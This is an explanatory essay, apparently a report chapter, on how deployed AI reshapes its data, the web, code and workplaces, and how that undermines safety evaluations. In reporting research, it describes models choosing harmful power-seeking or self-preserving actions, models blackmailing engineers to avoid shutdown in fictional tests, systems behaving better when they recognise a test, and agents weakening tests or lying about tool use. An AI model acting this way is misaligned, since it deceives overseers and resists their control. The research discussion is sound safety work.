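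*RAG Collapse* explains the process with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16 percent chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never roll a 2 again. More numbers disappear as you repeat the procedure. On average, the chance that two rolls differ falls from 83 percent to 29 percent after ten rounds. With a thousand rolls per round, it would fall only to about 82.5 percent, so large samples slow the drift a great deal but don't stop it. Rare outcomes disappear first, and a test made up of common cases would hardly detect their loss.

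Besides sampling, errors can also arise because a model is too small to represent the data or because training fails to find the best fit, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes in its summary of Shumailov's work.

The main reply is that developers do not have to throw away human text. Hardt analyses a model trained each round on a mixture in which a share λ comes from the previous model and the rest is real data. If P<sub>t</sub> is the model's distribution over next words after t rounds and P* is the real one, then

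$$P_t - P^{*} = \lambda^{t}\,(P_0 - P^{*}).$$

When only 10 percent of the data is real, the initial error shrinks by 10 percent each round and is below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the old model-written text in the pool, the error still vanishes, but much more slowly.

This calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out the sampling error that ruins the die. In Hardt's model, a system trained only on its own output would stay as it was. His result shows that some real data can correct errors a model inherits from its predecessors. The case that real data also prevent collapse rests on work he cites by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Bertrand and colleagues (both 2024), which found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop.

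*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This more pessimistic result seems to contradict the previous paragraph because people use "collapse" both for this failure to improve and for degenerating into repetitive text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* confirms that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

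Developers can also try to keep model-written text out of their training data by cleaning the data, or by watermarking or filtering their models' output. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a mathematical setting in which a model's past outputs reappear among its training examples. It proves that versions of these methods work in some cases and fail in others. For now, developers who keep good human data seem able to avoid total collapse, but a gradual loss of rare material is harder to rule out.

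### Does text about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

Training text also contains a lot about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained on this text might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when a user addresses it as an AI. Turner's *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* (2025) named this idea "self-fulfilling misalignment".

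*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then described situations to each model, such as designing its own successor, and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would bring it power or keep it running.

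The invented documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
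| Ordinary plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. Adding more bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. The filtered model is better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, though the filter removed over 9 percent of the training data and may have removed useful material too.

Companies train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this and instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, but they found that other ways of adding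 such text left a lasting increase in harmful choices.

These are small models choosing between two written answers, not AI agents doing long tasks. Larger models offer a suggestive case. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Their employer, Anthropic, now attributes its own model's behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The company's explanation fits the filtering result, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

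Neither case demonstrates a full loop, in which the behaviour of deployed models changes what people write about AI and the new text then changes later models. The first step is easy to believe, since reports of the blackmail tests are themselves text about misbehaving AI. Tice and colleagues tested only the second step. They found that adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, which gives safety researchers little reason to stop publishing.

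### What the theory leaves out

The basic theory assumes that the data respond fully to a new model before anyone retrains it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. Suppose that for the lender, only a fifth of the remaining change happens each year. The first model predicts a default rate of 10 percent, but defaults rise to 11 percent in the first year and 11.8 percent in the second, eventually approaching 15 percent. A lender who reviewed the model after one year would find an error of one percentage point and could easily attribute it to chance. In "stateful" versions of the theory, the next data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. Retraining can still converge, but developers may have to wait a long time to find out where it is heading.

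The basic theory also covers only one model. Suppose three lenders serve the same borrowers, and each percentage point of default that a lender predicts adds 0.4 points to the actual rate. If only one lender used a model, its predictions would settle at 16.7 percent, and a careful trial of that model would show this. If all three use models, they together add 1.2 points for each point they all predict, and when they retrain on the same defaults their predictions go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 percent and keep rising. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to several decision-makers, in which retraining converges if their influence on the data is limited enough. In the intensive care simulation, the kidney and mortality models each made the other less accurate, which suggests that interference between models matters in practice.

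Finally, "best achievable" means best according to the loss function, which usually measures prediction error. If each predicted point added 0.9 points of default, the lender's predictions would rise from 10 percent to 19, then 27.1, and approach 100. At 100 percent, everyone defaults as predicted, so the squared error is zero and the model is both stable and the best achievable. A real lender would stop long before then because it would be losing money.

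The lender could build that concern into the loss by adding a penalty of, say, 0.2 for each default. The best prediction would then be zero, with a total loss of 0.12, compared with 0.20 when everyone defaults. Retraining would still move the prediction toward 100 percent, because each round uses data collected under the previous model, and a new prediction can't change how many of those borrowers defaulted.

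## What are deployed AI systems changing now?

In the lender examples, the equations specify how borrowers respond to forecasts. For deployed AI systems, researchers have to measure the response, and in 2025 and 2026 they did so for web pages, software projects and, in one study, doctors' skill. Many other claimed changes are still only arguments or forecasts.

Some of these changes are side effects, like the traffic on the side road, but people also deliberately rebuild a machine's surroundings so that it can work in them.

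### Enveloping

Engineers call the space within which an industrial robot can work its envelope. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, uses "enveloping" to mean redesigning an environment around a limited machine. A dishwasher works well inside a waterproof box that people load, though it could not wash dishes at a sink. Amazon designed whole warehouses around its robotic shelves. Floridi expects driverless shuttles at airports long before a driverless school bus in his village, where the driver has to deal with snow and no signal.

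Floridi describes a trade-off in which a more capable machine needs less enveloping, or redesign of its environment to suit it. This redesign may burden people. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), he warned that people might have to adjust to their technologies because that is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work".

In a newspaper column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he went further and attributed the success of smart machines to friendlier surroundings, not to intelligence. That explanation fits a dishwasher much better than it fits the AI models of 2026, which can work with websites and code made for people. Enveloping still matters for evaluation because, on the web and in offices, people build much of the envelope after release and keep changing it. A dishwasher, by contrast, comes with its box, so a tester can examine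 both together.

### How much of the web has AI written?

The most careful estimate of how much web text involves AI comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data, at 71 dates between January 2019 and August 2026. By the last date, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

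Software that detects AI writing misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing. If f is the share of pages it flags, s the share of AI pages it catches and e the share of human pages it wrongly flags, the true share of AI pages is

$$p = \frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 18 percent of all pages, catching 70 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagging 2 percent of the human-written ones. Correcting for these errors gives a true AI-written share of 23.5 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and error rates that vary by kind of page. They estimated those rates from texts of known origin and from pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

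*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports a much lower figure. Pew ran one of the same detectors on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and flagged 10 percent, compared with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8 percent for English pages. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT existed. At that false-positive rate, it would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages for the true share to be 32.8 percent. The two teams may also have drawn the line between light and heavy editing differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages. So far, the size of the share is less certain than its trend.

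Both figures cover the whole web, including pages from before ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since then. Jonas Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite looked only at new articles and lists in English. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), it found that AI had written most of the text in about half of them, a share that has been level since early 2025.

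Even if AI's share of new pages stays constant, its share of all pages can rise. For example, a web of 100 pages might start with 10 written by AI. If 20 pages chosen at random are replaced each year, and AI writes half of the new ones, the number of AI pages rises to 18, then 24.4, then 29.5, and approaches 50. Growth in this example slows each year, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth was speeding up. AI must also be spreading in some other way, perhaps to kinds of page that Graphite did not sample, or through edits to old pages.

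How much of this text an AI system encounters depends on which sites it reads. The share is 27.5 percent on the least central sites, those with the fewest important links to them, and 11.6 percent on the most central. It is 29.5 percent on .com addresses and about 6 percent on American government and university sites.

AI clearly caused the increase in AI-written text, but the consequences of that increase are less certain. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that more AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate. The task of a model that searches the web has certainly changed, but it is unclear whether it has become harder. Model collapse is a further concern for developers.

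### Do AI systems prefer AI writing?

If AI systems choose what to read or buy, their preferences could affect what people publish. In *AI–AI bias*, published in 2025, Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models picked the AI-written description more often than a small group of human judges did, and the gap was largest for products. The comparison with human judges matters because a preference for AI text could simply mean that it was better written.

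A shopkeeper who expects AI agents as customers would then have a reason to let AI write the catalogue, and later agents would find more of the text they favour. The experiment did not test this feedback loop, only how models choose between descriptions. The models also tended to favour whichever description came first, so the researchers had to show each pair in both orders. A shop's page has only one order, which could affect an agent's choice more than the writing style does.

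### How much code has AI written?

Software developers record each change to a project as a "commit", and some AI coding agents sign theirs. Four recent counts use such traces. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 projects behind the most widely used software packages. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) follows 315,426 projects that had at least one commit with a trace of AI. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compares projects started before and after late August 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code.

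| Source | Unit | Share with a trace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to critical packages | 0.48% in August 2025, 5.32% in July 2026 |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits in projects with some AI use | 1.6% in December 2025, 6.7% in March 2026 |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | 26% of older ones, 72% of newer ones |
| Amplifying | Recent public pull requests | 17.8% on 1 December 2026 |

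The figures differ mainly because a project counts as using AI if it shows a single trace of it, while the share of commits depends on how much the agents do. Many of the newer projects are tools for AI agents, so their developers are hardly typical.

All four counts miss AI work that leaves no trace. The missing share may change over time, so some of the growth could come from more agents signing their work. Zarzycki (2026) found in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* that, among projects whose instructions to agents include rules on commit messages, about 7.5 percent forbid any mention of AI.

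A large AI share also does not show that agents have replaced human programmers. If people make 100 commits a week and agents add 20 that nobody would otherwise have made, the AI share is 17 percent even though people still make as many commits as before. The extra code could make a project easier or harder for the next agent to work on, depending on its quality, which these counts do not measure.

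### Workplaces and websites for agents

Programmers now write instructions for agents and keep them with the code, usually in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In October 2026 Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub and found such files in 26.3 percent of them, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The typical set of instructions is about 800 words long. In half of the projects that have instructions, programmers tell the agent to check its work before declaring it done, and in a few they forbid it to weaken a test to make the code pass.

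Software sometimes adds to these files too. Next.js, a tool for building websites, inserts a warning that its commands may differ from those in the model's training data. In 17.7 percent of projects with instructions, an AI agent signed the commit that added the first version, so agents may be writing some of their own instructions. People or agents later edited about four in five sets of instructions.

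This is a clear case of AI causing a change, because few people would write such a file without an agent to read it. It is less clear that the files make the agent's task easier. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several agents and found that they did not complete significantly more tasks with the files. The agents did follow the instructions, and they tested their code and explored the project more thoroughly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents finished faster and processed less text, but notes that the earlier work did not control for how the agents received the instructions. On this evidence, the files change how agents work, and perhaps make them a little more efficient, but do not make success much more likely.

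Redesigning a website may help more. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. The second version labelled its buttons more clearly for software and listed its products in a format that programs can read. Three AI models each attempted five shopping tasks ten times on each version. They fully succeeded in 89.3 percent of attempts on the redesigned site, compared with 49.3 percent on the ordinary one, and needed about 30 percent fewer steps on the redesigned site.

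Nearly all the gain came from three of the five tasks. In the comparison task, for example, success rose from 17 to 93 percent. Success at looking up the shop's policies rose only from 73 to 80 percent, which could be chance. Elnaffar and Rashidi tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast in a shop they had designed themselves, and all three are well behind the models of late 2026. Floridi's trade-off implies that better agents should gain less from the redesign.

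Few real websites have gone this far. In April 2026 the internet company Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited sites to see how ready they were for agents. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes them as "not very" ready. webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026) reports that only 4 percent of sites stated how AI may use their content, and fewer than 15 sites had adopted the newer standards that let agents identify themselves or find a site's services. It adds that website owners had until then mostly tried to keep AI crawlers out. Blocking is also a response to AI, but it makes an AI system's task harder.

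There is more argument than measurement about how deployed AI changes company procedures outside software. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes what may happen when an employer uses AI to screen job applications. Candidates rewrite their CVs to suit the software, recruiters change their criteria, and the personnel department revises its procedures to work with the tool or around it. Each step is plausible, but these changes could make screening easier or harder. A clearer CV helps the software, but one tuned to exploit its weaknesses makes screening harder.

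### Do doctors lose skill?

In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI in colonoscopies. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. After the centres introduced it at the end of 2021, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

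Before the doctors had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After they got it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

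The likely explanation is that doctors who get used to software pointing out growths search less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so something else may have changed in the same months. For example, the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more.

Another result suggests a further cause. In the later period, doctors who had the software's help found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the original 28.4 percent. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. If it helped here too, detection without it must have dropped for some reason, such as different patients or tired doctors. Loss of skill could also explain the lower rate, if the doctors had become less careful even with the software on. The study is therefore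 a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but weak evidence of how large it is or how long it lasts.

If the effect is real, the software's task has not changed, because the growths are no harder to see, but the doctor who is supposed to catch what the software misses has become less reliable. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a more extreme version in radiology, where junior doctors learn from images that AI has already marked, senior doctors lose practice, and both begin to miss what the AI misses. The AI then learns from diagnoses that the doctors have merely confirmed. This is a scenario rather than a finding, but if it happened, the AI's errors would be hidden, much as retraining hid the harm in the radiotherapy example.

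Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest why people might not notice. Users trust a system a little more each time it works, and serious failures are too rare to correct that trust. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. They offer this as a perspective and do not measure how common it is.

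### A conference doubles in size

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its last two editions received about 800 submissions each, but in November 2026 the public list for STOC 2027 contained 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its authors understood the subject, because it was hard to write one without that understanding.

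The committee responded with experimental rules that limit each author to five papers. Each submission is public and carries its authors' names, and one author has to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. AI systems can prove theorems as easily as before, but the rules make it harder for someone to turn a proof into a conference paper without learning what it means.

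AI is the most likely cause of the doubling, given its timing and the committee's explanation. Still, this is one conference in one year, and the new rules probably also affected the count, which might have been higher without the five-paper limit. The case also shows that an institution can respond within a year, although a conference committee can change its rules far more easily than a legislature or a hospital system can.

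### Dependence on particular models

A company that builds its work around one AI model may find that model hard to give up. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs call their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

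That warning is a forecast by politicians who want to restrict the models, and how long removal takes would vary widely. A company that sends questions to a model through a standard interface might switch in days. One that has trained the model further on its own data, and written its software around how the model behaves, would have to repeat much of that work and test the result. This adaptation makes the model's task easier, but it also makes the model slower to replace. The dependence comes from the companies' choices and the price of the alternatives, so AI caused it only in the sense that the product was worth adopting.

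Programming may depend on even fewer suppliers. Amplifying attributes 83 percent of visible agent output on GitHub to one product, Claude Code. The true share is probably lower, because only some tools sign their work by default, as Zarzycki notes. Amplifying also counts different units for different agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* puts Claude Code's share of AI-attributed commits at 50 percent in early 2026.

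### Could people gradually lose influence?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small changes of this sort could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They reason that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. For example, firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

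A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work, whatever its leaders think of them. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and the revenue comes from taxes on a few AI companies. People can still vote and protest, but officials have less to lose by ignoring them. AI could also replace the police and civil servants who might otherwise refuse an order.

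Competition drives the loss of human influence. A firm that keeps human managers to preserve that influence may lose business to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape laws and opinions. People therefore may not be able to rely on politics to correct the economy, or on culture to correct politics.

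AI systems that serve their users well would help them prevent this loss of influence. People could ask their AI to warn them, represent them in negotiations and find policies that protect their influence. This is a strong objection to the claim that the loss is inevitable, but it does not fully answer the point about competition, because assistants that each serve their own user well can still leave everyone worse off. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, AI booking agents reserve restaurant tables their users may not want, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. The evening ends with some tables empty and some people unable to get one. Solving this kind of problem takes an agreement or a rule. AI might make those easier to reach, but nobody yet knows by how much.

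Critics can also point out that people keep rights without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. The comparison is imperfect, because pensioners can rely on workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a society that needed hardly anyone's work would have no such group. But it shows that laws and habits can protect people long after an economic reason has gone. A related worry is that "human" influence may be the wrong thing to measure. If the owners of a few AI companies gained the power that everyone else lost, humans would still be in charge, and the remedy would be closer to competition law or a wealth tax than to a technical fix.

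The evidence so far is too limited to settle the matter. The findings that doctors detect fewer adenomas and that companies cannot easily change models fit the argument, but they also fit ordinary automation, which has displaced many kinds of work without ending people's influence over their governments. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could eventually replace people in nearly every role at once, but current adoption figures cannot confirm a claim about future systems. STOC is a small counterexample for now, because its committee noticed that AI had weakened an old safeguard and responded by putting a person back in the process.

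## Which assumptions of a safety evaluation stop holding?

The STOC committee, the Polish doctors and the programmers who write instruction files all changed how they work after AI arrived. Evaluators who test a system before release can only observe how such people work at the time. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system may recognise a test and behave better in it than in use. But deployment can make a test result misleading even if the system has no strategy, because the result depends on assumptions about users, comparison groups, human checkers, other agents and the system itself. The evidence that these assumptions fail is much stronger for some than for others.

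### Will people ask for the same things?

OpenAI simulates deployment by having an unreleased model answer real messages that users sent to its predecessor, so the method depends directly on users' habits. Williams and colleagues applied it to the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after its release but before looking at the real results.

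The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right. The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than guessing that nothing would change. It largely avoided the problem that worries Kovařík and colleagues, that a test can be recognized as a test. A model asked to judge whether conversations were tests flagged about 5 percent of both the simulated and the real ones, but at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations.

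A simulation can get the new model's behaviour exactly right and still give a bad forecast if people start asking for different things. If q<sub>k</sub> is the share of conversations of kind k, and r<sub>k</sub> is the rate of misbehaviour in them, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_k q_k\, r_k.$$

Suppose 1 percent of conversations are about medication, and the new model gives a harmful answer in 1 percent of those and in 0.01 percent of all others. That makes about 20 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. If the new model is so useful on medication that these conversations grow to 5 percent of the total, the number of harmful answers triples to about 60. The simulation would still have predicted 20, because its conversations came from users of the old model.

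In one forecast for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that 10.6 of every 100,000 replies would encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the real figure was 32.1. Williams and colleagues do not establish whether people had begun to use the model differently or the simulation was unrealistic in some other way. They regenerated only one reply per conversation, so their method cannot show an attachment that develops over weeks.

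There is also evidence that the assumption is fairly robust. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Although these conversations were about two years old, forecasts based on them were still useful. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations.

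But none of the four releases greatly changed what people could do with ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances". For example, if a release lets people hand over their email and bank accounts for the first time, no earlier conversation will contain a request that uses those accounts. Their main analysis also left out business customers, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. In a separate test on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, they simulated the tools as well, so convincingly that a model could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Simulating how people will respond to a new agent is harder. Cursor, which trains its own coding model, writes that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it".

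### What does "without AI" mean now?

To measure AI's effect, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who do not. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment with experienced open-source programmers. It randomly chose the tasks on which programmers could use AI, and found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In August 2025, it started a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it had concluded that the new data were unreliable and that it had to change the design (METR, 2026).

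The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

If programmers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, an experiment will make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the programmer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of only 8 percent on the remaining six tasks.

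METR's raw results showed a time saving of 18 percent for programmers who had also been in the first experiment and 4 percent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The programmers' attachment to AI was not the only reason the data was weak, because METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Still, this is a clear case of a technology's spread making its effect hard to measure.

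METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks. That would stop programmers from choosing their tasks, but they might still be out of practice at working without AI. Suppose a job took ten hours before AI, and now takes twelve without AI and nine with it. An experiment today would find that AI saves 25 percent of the time, but compared with how people used to work, it saves only 10 percent. The first figure measures what people would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow and the second measures what they have gained from it, so an evaluation that confuses the two will mislead.

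Researchers can still create a group without AI if they control the conditions closely enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, recruited in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet.

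The researchers had to do a lot to keep the internet-only group from using AI. They blocked chatbots, and the AI summaries that search engines now show, on participants' devices and the laboratory's network. They let participants read forums but not post on them, and prohibited study at home. Four of the 76 people in this group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Everyone had also taken a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment, and AI may have written some of the web pages that the internet group read. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the AI group was allowed to use them, so its conditions changed too.

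Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On one of these tasks, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but the results are compatible with no effect or with a doubling of the chance of success.

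This comparison group had an internet without AI, which hardly anyone outside a laboratory now has. It is the right group for measuring everything AI adds, but a company deciding whether to release one more model usually wants to know how much that model adds to the tools people already have.

### Small additions to a growing total

Developers sometimes defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many safety cases for AI make the comparative claim that the system is "no worse than baseline". If the baseline is the best tool available, every release raises the baseline for the next.

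Suppose a novice without AI has a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous task, and companies agree to release a model only if it gives the novice a chance less than 3 percentage points higher than the best tool already available does.

| Best tool available | Chance of success | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – |
| First model | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
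| Second model | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third model | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth model | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |

All four models pass, yet the chance of success has risen to more than two and a half times its original level. If the baseline were fixed at no AI, the second model would already have failed. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the models can come from different companies, since each company's release makes its competitors' next models look like smaller additions.

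Small steps are also hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 2,200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent. Detecting the whole rise from 5 to 13 percent would take about 200 per group. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group. If researchers ran a trial of that size for every release and compared each release only with the previous one, they would probably report no significant difference each time.

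The usual defence of this practice is that withholding a slightly better tool prevents little harm when a similar one is already available. This is sound for a single release. In the example, blocking the fourth model would lower a novice's chance of success by only 2 points. But the practice never requires anyone to decide whether a 13 percent chance is acceptable.

Williams and colleagues measured a real series of this kind, although it counts bad replies, not added risk. Across the four releases, the rate of disallowed violent content went from 7.7 per 100,000 replies to 11.3, 11.4 and 13.7. The last two increases were 1 and 20 percent, while the total increase was 78 percent. Other rates fell. Help with non-violent wrongdoing, for example, went from 31.0 to 11.4 per 100,000. Releases therefore do not always get worse, but comparing each model only with its predecessor could hide a trend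 in either direction.

### Are the checkers still checking?

Many developers count on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. If the system makes a dangerous error in a share e of its tasks, and the person catches a share c of those errors, the share of tasks in which an error gets through is

$$e\,(1-c).$$

If an AI makes an error in 1 percent of tasks and a checker catches 90 percent of those errors, one task in 1,000 ends with an uncaught error. If the checker starts catching only 70 percent, that rises to three in 1,000, though the AI is as accurate as before. Even if the next model makes half as many errors, a checker who still catches 70 percent will miss 1.5 per 1,000 tasks, which is more than at the start.

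There is little direct evidence that this is happening. The best-known result is the fall in adenoma detection among the Polish doctors, but that study had no comparison group. Some of METR's programmers said they often worked on something unrelated while an agent did its task. They were not watching the agent during that time, but they may have checked its work carefully afterwards.

Checkers also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. In the biology trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer. If a company tests a system with experts and it later becomes popular with beginners, the test will overstate how many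 errors users catch.

The same trial is some evidence that people don't always come to trust AI too much. Between weeks two and eight, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These models failed often enough for people to notice. Kasneci and Kasneci's argument about misplaced trust is about systems that rarely fail seriously, so it may apply better to the more reliable models of late 2026.

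### From one agent to many

Developers usually test a model as a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

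The researchers had made sure that no software could meet both goals. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 cases would therefore cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

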